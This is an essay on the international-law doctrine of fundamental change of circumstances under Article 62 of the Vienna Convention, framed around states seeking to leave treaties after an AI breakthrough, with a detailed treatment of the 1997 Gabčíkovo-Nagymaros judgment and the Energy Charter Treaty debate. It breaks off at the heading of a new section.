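# Fundamental change of circumstances as a legal ground to escape treaties after an AI breakthrough

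## The rule on changed circumstances and what it asks

Fundamental change of circumstances, also known by its older Latin name *rebus sic stantibus* ("things standing thus"), is a ground in international law for a state to end, leave or suspend a treaty when the conditions on which the treaty rested have changed. The modern rule is in Article 62 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the general code of 1969 on how states make, interpret and end treaties. Courts have hardly ever accepted the argument, but governments have used it for very different purposes. *Fundamental Change of Circumstances* (Schwelb, 1969) mentions the Austrian emperor, who dropped an agreement with the papacy in 1870 because the new dogma of papal infallibility had changed the other party, and Albania, which left the Warsaw Treaty in 1968 after the invasion of Czechoslovakia.

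Suppose an AI-leading state, one that controls much more capable artificial intelligence than its treaty partners, wants to leave an arms treaty and a trade agreement. Its foreign minister writes to the partners that the treaties no longer bind it because the world in which it signed them no longer exists. A weaker state might send a similar letter, arguing that it accepted limits when its rivals were its equals and cannot accept those limits now. Both states claim that a fundamental change of circumstances releases them from the treaty. Both attribute that change to an AI breakthrough, meaning a shift in AI capability large enough to change the military, economic or technical conditions under which states made their treaties.

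### Why a treaty binds, and how a state gets out

A treaty is a written agreement between states, governed by international law. The principle that makes it binding is *pacta sunt servanda*. Under Article 26 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. Salmon (2011), in *1969 Vienna Convention*, explains that a treaty could not have created this principle, because that treaty would be binding only if the principle already existed. Like most writers, he places it in customary international law, the unwritten law formed by general practice that states accept as legally required. He also records that the governments that approved Article 26 wanted other rules to temper it, and that they named the rule on changed circumstances as one of these.

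One reason for the rule on changed circumstances is that treaties tend to "freeze" the law at the moment of their adoption, as Binder puts it in *Change and the Law of Treaties*, while custom changes with what states do. Some of the resulting strain can be relieved without any party leaving the treaty. Judges can read a broad word such as "commerce" in its present-day sense, and good faith bars a party from making unreasonable demands. But a court may not rewrite a treaty when interpreting it. Only the parties can revise it, and they may never agree on how.

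Under Article 42 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may end, leave or suspend a treaty only as the treaty itself or the Convention allows. Part V of the Convention sets out a closed list of grounds. The International Court of Justice held states to that list in its 1997 judgment in a case between Hungary and Slovakia, according to Practice Source's *Ukraine and the Future of the Ottawa Convention*.

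| Way out | Article | What the state needs |
|---|---|---|
| The treaty's own terms | 54, 57 | An exit clause, which the state follows as written |
| Agreement | 54, 57 | The consent of all the parties |
| An implied right to leave | 56 | Proof that the parties intended one or that the nature of the treaty implies it, plus twelve months' notice |
| A later treaty | 59 | A new treaty among all the parties that replaces the old one |
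| Material breach | 60 | Another party's repudiation of the treaty, or its violation of an essential provision |
| Impossibility | 61 | The disappearance or destruction of something indispensable to performance |
| Fundamental change of circumstances | 62 | The conditions below |
| Broken diplomatic relations | 63 | A treaty that cannot work without such relations |
| A new peremptory norm | 64 | A conflict with a new rule from which no state may depart |

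Part V also lets a state challenge its original consent to a treaty, for instance because of fraud or coercion. A plea of changed circumstances differs because it concerns a treaty that was valid when it was signed.

### The five conditions

Article 62 comes almost unchanged from the *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties*, which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of jurists, finished in 1966. The commentary to the draft articles breaks the test into five conditions, and a state must meet all of them.

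The change must concern circumstances that existed when the parties concluded the treaty. The state therefore has to name a fact from that time that no longer holds, and saying only that "the world" has changed is not enough. Milan Bartoš, the Yugoslav member of the Commission, gave the example of trade treaties that a country had signed as a farming country, before it industrialised.

The change must also be fundamental. In the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 834th meeting* (1966), one member pressed his colleagues to make it plain that a mere change of circumstances would not be enough. Nobody ever defined the word, and the Dutch delegate at the Vienna conference complained that it was impossible to know with certainty what "fundamental", "essential basis" or "radically" meant. Schwelb concedes that the critics have a point, but answers that every legal system uses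 open terms like these, such as the "reasonable man" of English law, and that the real problem is who gets to apply them.

The parties must not have foreseen the change. Lawyers still disagree about this condition, and it gets its own discussion below.

The old circumstance must also have been an essential basis of consent, meaning that the parties would not have agreed to be bound without it. The article refers to the consent of "the parties", in the plural, so one government's private reason for signing should not be enough. The Commission accepted that a state could rely on a general upheaval outside the treaty, but only if the upheaval altered a circumstance that had been an essential basis of consent. An argument based on a revolution in technology has to meet that condition.

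Sir Humphrey Waldock, who prepared the Commission's drafts as its Special Rapporteur, wanted an express bar on governments invoking their own changes of policy. Roberto Ago of Italy agreed, arguing that otherwise there would be no use in concluding treaties. But other members were thinking of alliance treaties, which a new government's realignment might make unworkable for both sides. The Commission left the bar out and relied on the definition in the article to prevent abuse.

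The last condition is that the change must radically transform the obligations "still to be performed", making them essentially different from what the state promised. The condition is not met if a treaty becomes a bad bargain, or loses its point for one side, but the duties under it stay the same. The phrase "still to be performed" also excludes whatever the parties have already done. At Vienna, the Italian delegate singled out this condition as the new idea in the article, and the Polish delegate thought that only "utterly unusual circumstances" could ever satisfy it.

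### Two exclusions, and the choice of suspension

Even a state that meets all five conditions cannot use the plea against a treaty that establishes a boundary. The Commission feared that the rule would otherwise become a source of "dangerous frictions", and it chose wording that covers treaties that cede territory as well as those that draw boundaries. Afghanistan and Morocco wanted to remove the exclusion, while the United States wanted to extend it to any treaty "establishing territorial status". The American amendment failed by 14 votes to 43, with 28 abstentions, according to Schwelb.

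The other exclusion applies to a state that caused the change by its own breach, whether of the treaty in question or of some other obligation to a treaty partner. Waldock's draft of 1963 would have barred the plea whenever the state had caused the change or substantially contributed to it, lawfully or not. Bartoš objected with his example of the industrialising farm country, which had done nothing wrong, and the Commission dropped the idea. Pakistan later proposed to exclude any change that a party had deliberately created, but few states showed interest. A state may therefore rely on a change it caused, provided that it broke no obligation to its treaty partners in doing so. This is probably the most useful point in the drafting record for a country that has built its own lead in AI.

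A state that could terminate a treaty may choose to suspend it instead. Termination ends the treaty's obligations for the future, whereas suspension stops them for a time and leaves the treaty in existence. During the suspension, the parties must not do anything that would obstruct the treaty's return to operation. Suspension requires the same five conditions as termination, even though its effects are milder.

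Two further provisions narrow the plea. Under Article 44, a state must normally apply the plea to the whole treaty. It may apply it to particular clauses only if the change concerns those clauses alone, they can be separated from the rest, the other parties' consent did not depend on them, and continuing to perform the rest would not be unjust. Under Article 45, a state that knows the facts and keeps acting as if the treaty were in force can lose the plea.

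### From an implied clause to an objective rule

For most of the doctrine's history, lawyers supposed that treaties, or at least those without an end date, contained a tacit condition that they would hold only while circumstances stayed the same. A related line of thought concerned how much harm a state had to accept to keep a treaty. Kulaga (2019), in *A Renaissance of the Doctrine of Rebus Sic Stantibus?*, traces it to Hugo Grotius, the 17th-century Dutch jurist, who held that a treaty lost its force if performing it led to the ruin of the state, but not if it merely led to some loss. By about 1900, writers such as Georg Jellinek and Erich Kaufmann had made this into a right to abandon treaties that threatened a state's self-preservation or "vital development".

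The problem was that each state judged its own vital interests. Hersch Lauterpacht observed in 1933 that when governments did break treaties in the name of the doctrine, their survival had not been at stake, unless one counted every shift in power that let a state ignore a burdensome duty without punishment. National courts often acknowledged the doctrine but always found a reason not to apply it. In 1932 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, rejected France's use of the doctrine against Switzerland on the facts and expressly declined to decide whether the rule existed.

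In the 1960s, the Commission rejected the implied clause as a fiction. It explained in its commentary that parties had mostly never thought about a change of circumstances, and would probably have dealt with it differently if they had. Searching for their supposed intentions also invited subjective readings and abuse. The Commission instead wrote an objective rule of law based on equity and justice, and left the Latin phrase out of the article so that nobody would read the old theory back into it. It also refused to confine the rule to treaties without an end date, because the 20th century had shown how much circumstances could change in ten or twenty years.

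Many of the drafters distrusted the rule. Gilberto Amado, the Brazilian member, recalled that his generation had learned to see it as a "serpent of the law". The commentary's reason for keeping it is that if a treaty becomes a heavy burden and the other side refuses to talk, a state with no lawful remedy may act outside the law. The plea was meant to be a "safety-valve", and above all a way to press the other party to compromise. The Commission expected few cases, because most modern treaties run for short terms or let a party leave on notice.

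The drafters were very worried that, because circumstances are always changing, any state could easily allege that a change had undone a treaty, and no court had general power to check. They therefore worded Article 62 negatively, so that a fundamental change "may not be invoked" unless certain conditions hold. At Vienna, Venezuela proposed a positive wording, under which a change could be invoked if the conditions held. This would have made little logical difference, but the other delegates cared about the emphasis. France complained that the amendment turned "the exception into the rule", and Venezuela withdrew it. In its 1997 judgment, as Kulaga notes, the International Court of Justice treated the negative wording as a clear indication that the plea belongs only to exceptional cases.

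### Foreseen or merely foreseeable

Under the Commission's 1963 draft, a state lost the plea only if the parties had foreseen the change and had also provided for its consequences in the treaty. The second requirement was dropped in January 1966. The drafting committee met in private, and Schwelb could find nothing in the records to explain the cut. As a result, a state can no longer plead a change that the parties foresaw but did not provide for.

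The cut also left a flaw in the grammar. Read literally, the article forbids a state to invoke an *unforeseen* change unless the change meets the conditions, but sets no conditions for foreseen changes, which would then be easier to invoke. No one thinks the drafters meant this. Schwelb thought the conference could easily repair the sentence, but the conference left it unchanged in the final text.

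The current dispute is over proof that a change was foreseen. Robert Kolb, who teaches international law in Geneva, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026) that the plea is excluded only if the parties actually foresaw the change, which must be proved. It is not enough that they could have foreseen it. He reasons that parties who foresaw a change and wrote nothing about it evidently did not think it fundamental, so they cannot call it fundamental later. Tribunals have been less strict about the difference between foreseen and foreseeable changes. In 1997 the International Court of Justice declined to regard advances in environmental knowledge as "completely unforeseen", which sounds more like a judgment about what governments should have expected than a finding about what the two governments in the case did expect.

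The wording of the article supports Kolb's reading. But there is often little evidence of what negotiators had in mind, and a judge who lacks it will be tempted to infer that they knew what informed people of their time knew. The choice of test matters most when experts were publicly discussing a change that the diplomats never raised. In that case, the plea meets this condition on Kolb's reading but probably fails it under a foreseeability test, so a treaty's date is important to any argument based on AI.

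In 2019 the British Attorney General, Geoffrey Cox, suggested that the United Kingdom might invoke a fundamental change of circumstances to leave the planned protocol on Northern Ireland. Critics answered, Kulaga reports, that a state cannot rely on a change it already foresaw when it concluded the treaty.

Parties can also write their expectations into the treaty, but the drafters disagreed about whether such terms could displace the general rule. André Gros of France pointed to economic treaties with their own remedies for "serious disequilibrium", and argued that where such a remedy exists the parties must use it instead of the general rule. Bartoš and Mustafa Yasseen of Iraq held that no treaty could contract out of the rule. Bartoš warned that strong states would otherwise always press weak ones to sign the protection away. Waldock was startled by the suggestion, and the Commission as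 a whole did not adopt it. Schwelb agrees with Waldock, partly because a rule that the United States and others opposed even in its ordinary form could hardly be one that no state may set aside. If that is right, a well-drafted clause on technological change can displace the plea, at least for the changes it covers.

### Notice, objection and the missing judge

A state that has a good plea still has to follow a procedure. Under Articles 65 to 68 it must:

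1. notify the other parties in writing of what it proposes to do and why;
2. wait at least three months for objections, except in cases of special urgency;
3. if nobody objects, carry out the measure through a formal instrument, which normally bears the signature of the head of state, the head of government or the foreign minister;
4. if anybody does object, seek a solution with the others by peaceful means, such as negotiation, mediation or arbitration.

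The state may withdraw its notice at any time before the notice takes effect. If another party demands performance or alleges a violation, the state may raise the plea as a defence even if it gave no earlier notice. It may not declare the treaty over and immediately stop performing.

If an objection is still unresolved after twelve months, Article 66 sends a dispute about changed circumstances to a conciliation commission, whose report is not binding. One side can take a dispute to the International Court of Justice under that article only if it concerns peremptory norms. A court can therefore rule on a plea of changed circumstances only if the states have accepted its jurisdiction in some other way. The 1966 draft did not provide even for conciliation. In remarks reproduced by AALCO (the Asian-African legal consultative body), Turkey found an "obvious lack of balance" in a text that introduced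 such a ground for leaving treaties without compulsory adjudication.

Courts have rarely ruled on this plea. Kolb writes that no international tribunal has found a fundamental change since the Convention entered into force in 1980, though in 1998 the European Union's own court let a suspension on this ground stand. The record may show that the test is nearly impossible to meet, but it also reflects how seldom a state that makes the plea has to defend it before judges.

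### Which states the Convention binds

The Convention had 118 parties in the spring of 2026, according to the United Nations' register entry for the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). Seychelles joined in May, according to Overheid.nl's entry on the *Vienna Convention on the law of treaties* (1969), and a later copy of the United Nations data lists 119. Several of the most powerful states are not parties.

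| State | Position | Article 66 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Signed in April 1970, never ratified | Does not apply |
| China | Party since 1997 | Reservation against it |
| Russia | Party since 1986, then as the Soviet Union | Reservation against it |
| India | Never signed or joined | Does not apply |
| France | Never signed or joined | Does not apply |

The Vienna Convention also excludes many older treaties. Under Article 4, it applies only to treaties that states concluded after it entered into force for them. Of the bilateral treaties among these five states, the Convention itself applies only to those that China and Russia have concluded since October 1997.

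Reservations further limit where Article 62 applies as treaty law. Finland and Iceland have declared that if a state rejects the procedure in Article 66, they do not consider themselves bound towards that state by the Part V provisions the procedure covers. China rejects Article 66, so Article 62 does not apply as treaty law between China and Iceland. Argentina and Chile rejected the substance of the rule, with Chile citing the "immutability of treaties".

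Customary law fills most of these gaps. In rulings collected by Kulaga, the International Court of Justice (in 1973 and 1997) and the European Union's court (in 1998) treated Article 62 as in many respects a statement of customary law. The Energy Charter's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62*, a note from the body behind a multilateral energy treaty, also describes the rule as well-established custom for exceptional cases. States outside the Vienna Convention have used the rule too. The United States suspended a shipping convention in August 1941 because of changed circumstances, although in 1967 it told the drafters that the article's dangers outweighed its value as a safety valve. India relied on changed circumstances in a letter to Pakistan of 24 April 2025, according to Bar and Bench's *Unilateral Abeyance*.

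A state leading in AI would therefore face much the same five conditions whether or not it had joined the Convention, but the procedure would differ. Customary law has no three-month waiting period or conciliation commission. Kolb finds, however, that it does require a state to consult the other parties, and he concludes that one state's declaration is not enough to suspend a treaty.

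## Hungary and Slovakia, 1997: the narrow reading

The International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabcikovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary / Slovakia)* (1997) was about a half-built system of dams on the Danube. Hungary had tried to leave the treaty under which it was building the dams with Czechoslovakia, arguing that the politics, economics and science behind the treaty had changed. The Court dealt with that argument in one of the judgment's 155 paragraphs. Lawyers still rely on that paragraph, as they did in 2022 in a dispute over energy investment.

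### The dams and the halt

Hungary and Czechoslovakia signed the treaty on 16 September 1977. It covered about 200 kilometres of river between Bratislava and Budapest. A reservoir at Dunakiliti would feed a bypass canal with a 720-megawatt power plant at Gabčíkovo, on the Czechoslovak side. Hungary would build a smaller dam and plant further downstream, at Nagymaros. The two states would split the costs and the electricity equally and would own the main works together, as "a single and indivisible operational system". The main aims were electricity, better navigation and flood protection. The treaty had no exit clause.

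The design relied on holding the river back in a reservoir and releasing it through Gabčíkovo's turbines twice a day, when demand for electricity was highest. The dam at Nagymaros would even out the surges. The technical plan left at least 50 cubic metres of water per second in the old riverbed, rising to 200 in the growing season if needed. The canal beside it was built to carry 4,000. Hungary later argued that the design would dry out the wetlands along the river and damage the wells that supplied two-thirds of Budapest's water.

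In 1983 Hungary asked to slow the work, mostly for economic reasons, and in February 1989 the two states agreed to speed it up. Three months later, facing intense criticism at home, the Hungarian government suspended work at Nagymaros, and in October it abandoned that dam. The Hungarian Academy of Sciences had advised that nobody knew enough about the environmental risks to call them acceptable. By then the dam at Gabčíkovo was about 85 per cent complete, and the one at Dunakiliti about 90 per cent.

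Both countries changed governments that winter. The new Hungarian government called the whole project a "mistake". The Czechoslovak president described it as a totalitarian monument "against nature", but pointed out that the Gabčíkovo plant already existed.

Czechoslovakia had warned in October 1989 that it would go ahead alone if Hungary did not resume work. Its scheme, known as Variant C, was a dam at Čunovo, where both banks were Czechoslovak, about ten kilometres upstream of Dunakiliti. Construction started in November 1991. On 19 May 1992 Hungary gave notice that the treaty would end on 25 May. In October Czechoslovakia dammed the river and sent 80 to 90 per cent of its water into the canal.

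Hungary tried to sue that month, but it conceded that the Court had no jurisdiction. Slovakia took over the project when Czechoslovakia split up in 1993, and the case went ahead only because Hungary and Slovakia signed a special agreement to submit it to the Court.

### Hungary's changes and the Court's answers

Hungary defended its notice of termination on five grounds: necessity, impossibility of performance, a fundamental change of circumstances, breach by Czechoslovakia, and new rules of environmental law. Both states joined the Vienna Convention only after concluding their 1977 treaty, so the Court applied Article 62 as customary law.

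Hungary argued that several circumstances had changed between 1977 and 1992. The treaty had been a "vehicle" for socialist integration, which no longer existed. Both states had suddenly become market economies, which upset the basis of the joint investment. A scheme run by one state was replacing the single joint system. Czechoslovakia had turned a flexible framework into an "immutable norm". And a treaty meant to be consistent with environmental protection had become "a prescription for environmental disaster". The Court regrouped these points and answered them in paragraph 104 of the judgment.

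| Change | The Court's answer | Condition it failed |
|---|---|---|
| End of the socialist political order | Relevant in 1977, but not closely enough linked to the treaty's object and purpose | Essential basis of consent, and radical transformation of obligations |
| Move to market economies | The same | The same two |
| Falling profitability | Perhaps lower than in 1977, but the record did not show a fall large enough to transform the obligations | Radical transformation of obligations |
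| New environmental knowledge | Not "completely unforeseen", and the treaty had articles that could take account of it | Unforeseen change |
| New environmental law | The same | Unforeseen change |
| All the changes together | Still not enough to transform what remained to be done | Radical transformation of obligations |

This paragraph leaves out two of Hungary's complaints, about the one-sided scheme and the inflexible partner. The Court dealt with Variant C separately, as an alleged breach.

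The Court assessed the political argument against the treaty's purposes, which were energy, flood control and navigation. A change of regime does not make any of these pointless. The Court read the essential-basis condition demandingly, requiring a close link between the circumstance and the treaty's object and purpose. The two communist governments may well never have signed the treaty outside the Soviet bloc, and that might seem sufficient on the bare wording of Article 62. Because the Court addressed the essential-basis condition and the radical transformation of obligations in a single sentence, it is hard to tell whether the political argument would have failed on the first alone.

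In its answer on profitability, the Court did not rule out that a severe enough collapse in a project's value could transform the parties' obligations. But it is hard to see how this would work in practice, because Hungary's duty to pour concrete at Nagymaros was the same whether or not anyone could sell the electricity at a profit. Slovakia had made roughly this argument against all the changes Hungary listed, saying that none had altered the nature of the two states' obligations.

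The phrase "completely unforeseen" has contributed to the disagreement over whether a change must have been actually foreseen, or merely foreseeable, to rule out the plea. Both states had carried out many scientific and technical studies before they signed, and the treaty had articles on water quality, nature and fishing. In another part of the judgment, the Court inferred from those articles that environmental protection "had not escaped the parties". That is some evidence that the parties did foresee the issue, so Hungary might have lost even on Kolb's reading.

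In 1977 the parties foresaw that dams can harm a river, but not what ecologists would be saying in 1989. Whether anyone foresaw a change depends heavily on how generally one describes it, and the Court described this one very generally. An argument based on AI would face the same difficulty, because negotiators have been expecting better computers for decades.

### A treaty that can absorb new knowledge

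The Court's separate answer on the environment matters more for claims based on scientific or technical progress. Articles 15 and 19 of the 1977 treaty required the two states to ensure that the dams did not impair the Danube's water quality and to meet their obligations to protect nature. Article 20 required measures to protect fishing. None of these articles specified flows or filters. For water and nature, the treaty left the means to the Joint Contractual Plan, a technical document that the two governments amended frequently until 1989.

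Suppose ecologists discover, twelve years after signature, that 50 cubic metres per second is too little to sustain life in the old riverbed. The parties can then agree on a larger flow in the plan. This changes how they protect the river, but their duty to protect it is still the one they accepted in 1977. Because the discovery has not transformed that obligation, it gives neither state a legal ground to leave the treaty.

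The Court called these "evolving provisions" and said that by including them the parties had recognised that the project might need to change. It also held that the two states must assess the plant's risks by current environmental standards, not those of 1977. Hungary's environmental evidence was therefore a reason to run the dams differently but not to end the treaty.

Many treaties on technical subjects can be adapted in a similar way, through a broadly worded standard, an annex that the parties can update, or a joint commission that meets every year. A state that pleads new technology against such a treaty will be told to use these means instead. That reply is much weaker when the treaty fixes a number or names a particular device and has no procedure for revising either. One therefore needs to check what the treaty lets the parties adjust before asking how dramatic the technical change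 is.

The weak point in the Court's reasoning is that adjustment requires both parties to cooperate. Hungary wanted work to stop while scientists studied the risks, and Czechoslovakia was willing to study them but not to stop. Hungary argued that this refusal breached Articles 15, 19 and 20. The Court did not find enough evidence that Czechoslovakia had consistently refused to consult, and it thought Hungary had contributed to the failure of the talks by halting its own work. It therefore did not have to decide what happens if one party blocks every adjustment.

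### Necessity, impossibility and breach

Necessity belongs to a different branch of law from fundamental change of circumstances. It excuses a state for breaking an obligation but leaves the obligation in place. Hungary first used it to justify halting work in 1989, and then to justify ending the treaty, on the theory that a temporary emergency had become permanent.

The excuse works only if a grave and imminent peril threatens an essential interest of the state and breaking the obligation is the only way to protect that interest. The breach must not seriously damage an essential interest of the other state, and the state invoking the excuse must not have contributed to the situation. The International Court of Justice readily accepted that the environment around the dams was an essential interest of Hungary, but not that the peril was established or imminent in 1989. In its own report, the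 Hungarian Academy had asked for at least five years of monitoring after Gabčíkovo was finished so that a trustworthy forecast could be made. The Court held that uncertainty of this kind, however serious, could not prove that a peril existed.

The Court did add that a distant danger can be imminent if it is already clear that the danger is certain and inevitable. This helps a state with firm evidence of slow damage, but not one that fears a catastrophe experts still dispute. A government that wanted to suspend its obligations because of what AI systems might do in ten years could therefore probably not rely on it.

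Hungary also had other options. It could have tipped gravel into the river below Nagymaros to replace what the current washed away, or treated river water for Budapest, which would have cost more. It had also contributed to the situation by asking for the work to be slowed down, then sped up, and then stopping it. Even a successful defence would not have ended the treaty. It might have been "dormant" during the emergency, but the duty to perform would have revived afterwards. Hungary admitted that it would have to compensate its partner in any case.

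The defence of impossibility, under Article 61, requires the permanent loss of an indispensable object, usually a physical thing. Hungary argued that the lost object was a joint economic investment, operated by both states and consistent with environmental protection. The Court did not decide whether a legal arrangement can be an "object". It found that this arrangement had not definitively ceased to exist, because Articles 15, 19 and 20 of the 1977 treaty still gave the parties the means to rebalance economic and ecological needs. If joint operation had become impossible, this was originally because Hungary had not built its share of the works, and a state cannot rely on an impossibility that results from its own breach. The Court also recalled that governments at the Vienna conference had refused to extend Article 61 to cases such as serious financial difficulty.

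Hungary's argument that Czechoslovakia had breached the treaty failed on timing. The Court considered building Variant C on Czechoslovak soil to be lawful preparation, which the government could still have abandoned. In its view, Czechoslovakia breached the treaty only when it diverted the river in October 1992, five months after Hungary's notice of termination. Stephen Schwebel, the Court's president, dissented on this point. He thought construction and operation were inseparable, so a material breach was already under way in May. Hungary came closer to winning on this argument than on changed circumstances, and it might have done better to wait until autumn. But the majority also held that Hungary's earlier misconduct had damaged its right to terminate, and would have done so even if the breach had come first.

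### Six days' notice, and two states in the wrong

Hungary's prime minister had threatened in February 1992 to terminate the treaty, and in March its parliament had authorised termination if Czechoslovakia did not stop work by 30 April. The formal notice, however, came only six days before the termination was to take effect.

Both states agreed that the procedural rules in Articles 65 to 67 of the Vienna Convention at least generally reflected customary law and contained principles based on good faith. The Court did not impose the Convention's three-month notice period. It repeated an earlier statement that the right length of notice varies from case to case, and that the parties should settle it by consulting and negotiating in good faith. It then confirmed that the termination was premature, noting that Hungary had not suffered any injury from Czechoslovak acts on either date in May, but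 did not specify how many days' notice would have been enough.

The judges held by fourteen votes to one that Hungary had not been entitled to stop the work, by ten to five that Czechoslovakia had not been entitled to put Variant C into operation, and by eleven to four that Hungary's notice had not ended the treaty.

Slovakia had defended Variant C as an "approximate application" of the treaty, the closest that Czechoslovakia could get to the agreed project without Hungary's cooperation. The Court replied that even if such a principle existed, it could operate only within the limits of the treaty, which required joint ownership and joint operation. Binder agrees, because there are no clear criteria for how far an approximate application may depart from the treaty. Variant C was not a lawful countermeasure either. Czechoslovakia could respond to Hungary's breach, but taking control of most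 of a shared river was out of proportion to the injury.

Hungary also argued that a treaty could not survive once both parties had repudiated it. Judge Francisco Rezek agreed, but the majority saw "disturbing implications" in letting one state set aside a treaty that both had spent years and a great deal of money carrying out, merely because both had broken it. The treaty could end on that basis only if both states consented.

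The treaty therefore still bound both states, but the Court did not order anyone to build the missing dam at Nagymaros. Both sides had in effect given up peak operation, and without it there was "no longer any point" in building the dam. The Court also thought it would be out of touch with reality to order them to demolish the works at Čunovo and return to the original design. It told them to negotiate in good faith over how to achieve the treaty's aims, to run Variant C jointly unless they agreed otherwise, and to find a satisfactory flow for the old riverbed. It explained that under *pacta sunt servanda* the duty of good faith is as important as the treaty's binding force, and that here good faith meant the treaty's purpose should prevail over its literal application.

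Each state owed the other compensation, and the Court suggested that both could drop their claims. The cost of the works was a separate matter, and Hungary would have to pay a proportionate part of it to share in the benefits of Čunovo.

The Court insisted that facts created by wrongful conduct do not determine the law, but those facts still affected the outcome. Hungary lost on almost every legal argument about its own conduct, yet it did not have to build the dam it had abandoned. Slovakia kept a working power plant even though it lost on the diversion of the Danube. A state that leaves a treaty on an invalid ground may therefore still change what a court can sensibly order years later, although it will owe compensation.

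### What became of the project

The two governments did not reach the quick settlement the Court had hoped for. In September 1998 Slovakia asked for an additional judgment, saying that Hungary was unwilling to carry out the first one. Talks resumed, and the request remained pending for almost nineteen years. According to the International Court of Justice's press release *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (2017), Slovakia withdrew the request in June 2017 and Hungary did not object. Both states kept the right to ask the Court to rule on how to carry out the original judgment.

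Binder describes the case as still pending because the parties have not found a solution. The 2017 withdrawal ended the only open proceeding, but she is right that leaving revision to the parties can end in stalemate, as it did here with only two states involved.

Hungary and Slovakia still disagree over the river's water. In 1995, while the case was under way, an interim agreement between them set an average flow of 400 cubic metres per second in the old riverbed. It was due to lapse soon after the judgment. During the drought of August 2026, Hungary asked Slovakia to release more water from Gabčíkovo. The Slovak environment minister, Tomáš Taraba, refused and described the same 400 cubic metres per second as his country's international commitment, according to ta3's *Nízky Dunaj vyvoláva spor* (2026). But Slovakia promised to maintain that flow and to give Hungary priority for extra water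 if the rain reached Slovakia first, according to Rádio RSI English's *Slovakia Continues Water Support for Hungary*. By then, the low river had forced Hungary's nuclear plant at Paks to cut its output.

### Does the reading leave any use for the rule?

An obvious criticism of paragraph 104 is that it leaves almost no cases in which Article 62 could apply. Between 1977 and 1992 both parties changed their political and economic systems, the bloc they belonged to collapsed, and environmental science and law developed quickly. If these changes together do not amount to a fundamental change, a government may reasonably wonder what would. Árnadóttir (2016), in *Termination of Maritime Boundaries Due to a Fundamental Change of Circumstances*, observes that the Court has always been reluctant to apply the doctrine, as have national courts.

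The argument for the narrow reading is that treaties would be worth little if upheavals like those of 1989 could undo them. If the end of socialism had released Hungary from a dam treaty, it would presumably have released every former communist state from many other agreements, just when their neighbours most needed to know which ones still held. The Court said that the stability of treaty relations requires limiting the plea to exceptional cases. Gros, the French member of the International Law Commission, had gone further in 1963, warning that casting doubt on the durability of treaties would ruin international law.

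The reply is convincing on the facts of this case, because Czechoslovakia was willing to negotiate. In October 1989 it offered to discuss environmental guarantees and to limit or even exclude peak operation, the source of most of Hungary's worries, although it wanted Hungary to begin preparing to close off the river at Dunakiliti immediately. The reply is weaker where a treaty is rigid and the other side refuses to compromise, and the decades of inconclusive talks after 1997 suggest that a duty to negotiate is a poor substitute for a way to leave the treaty.

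The plea can still succeed under the Court's reading. Árnadóttir's subject, maritime boundaries, offers a promising example. States draw these boundaries by reference to their coasts, and a coast can change drastically if an island sinks or a volcano creates a new one. She argues that the ban on using the plea against boundary treaties covers only the limits of sovereign territory, so a state could still use it against a treaty dividing fishing zones or the continental shelf. Not everyone will accept her reading of the ban. But under the 1997 test, the loss of an island would support the plea much better than the end of socialist integration did, because the parties measured the boundary from the island and its loss changes what each of them has to concede. A plea is more likely to succeed when the treaty's terms depend on the changed fact than when that fact is part of the historical background.

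### Climate change and the Energy Charter Treaty

The Energy Charter Treaty of 1994 protects foreign investors in the energy sector and lets them bring arbitration claims against governments. By November 2022, seven European states, including France, Germany and Spain, had announced that they would leave because they thought the treaty obstructed climate policy. The treaty has an exit clause, so they did not need Article 62 to leave. Their problem was the sunset clause in Article 47, which protects existing investments for twenty years after a state withdraws.

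The treaty's secretariat responded with a note on whether changed circumstances could get rid of the sunset clause as well. The note did not rule this out, but it set out the conditions and, on foreseeability, quoted the Court's "completely unforeseen" sentence. This fairly clearly implied that if two communist governments could not call environmental science unforeseen in the 1970s, governments that signed an energy treaty in 1994 could hardly call climate change unforeseen.

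Raza Ali, a recent law graduate, answered in *VCLT's Article 62*, published by the International Institute for Sustainable Development, a think tank. He conceded that climate change was foreseeable. The United Nations' climate panel had published its first report in 1990, and the preamble to the Energy Charter Treaty mentions the UN climate convention. But he argued that the negotiators did not foresee that investors' claims under the treaty, or just the threat of them, would deter governments from phasing out fossil fuels. Only four of the 1,190 known cases brought by investors against states predate the treaty's signing, and the first under this treaty dates from 2001. Since then an arbitral tribunal had awarded a British oil company €241 million against Italy over a ban on offshore drilling, and two energy companies had together claimed more than €2 billion from the Netherlands.

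Ali also objected to how the secretariat had used the Court's sentence. He wrote that Hungary lost on this point because the Danube treaty had articles that let the parties add new environmental rules. The Energy Charter Treaty's article on the environment gives states no such protection against investors' claims, and he expected the negotiations to modernise the treaty to fail. Citing a leading commentary on the Vienna Convention, he argued that a state must first use a treaty's own means of adjustment, but may invoke Article 62 if negotiations produce nothing within a reasonable time. That rule would cover a situation the Court did not have to address in 1997, in which a treaty partner blocks every adjustment.

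This is a fair criticism of the note, which quoted only half of the Court's reasoning. The rest of Ali's case is harder to accept. A treaty that lets investors sue governments over their energy policies was always likely to produce such claims, even if nobody guessed how many or about what. On the essential basis of consent, he argued that the negotiators would have drafted the treaty differently had they known, for instance with an exception for fossil fuels, but the condition concerns whether they would have signed at all.

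The biggest obstacle is the requirement that the change radically transform the obligations. In 2022 governments owed investors the same protection that they had promised in 1994, but providing it had become harder. Ali treated a heavy enough burden as sufficient, and the Energy Charter note had encouraged this reading by describing the condition as a change that makes performance "unduly burdensome". Article 62 does not say that, and the Court had rejected Hungary's argument about falling profitability because the obligations had not been transformed.

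A tribunal that followed the 1997 judgment would therefore probably have rejected the plea, though for a different reason than the one the secretariat stressed. Supporters of treaty stability could add that the parties to the Energy Charter Treaty had clearly considered withdrawal and chosen to protect investors for twenty years afterwards. The critics see this as the kind of case a safety valve is for, since a government that left the treaty in 2022 could still face claims under it in the 2040s.

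## Ironclads in 1870 and trawlers in 1972: two claims built on new technology

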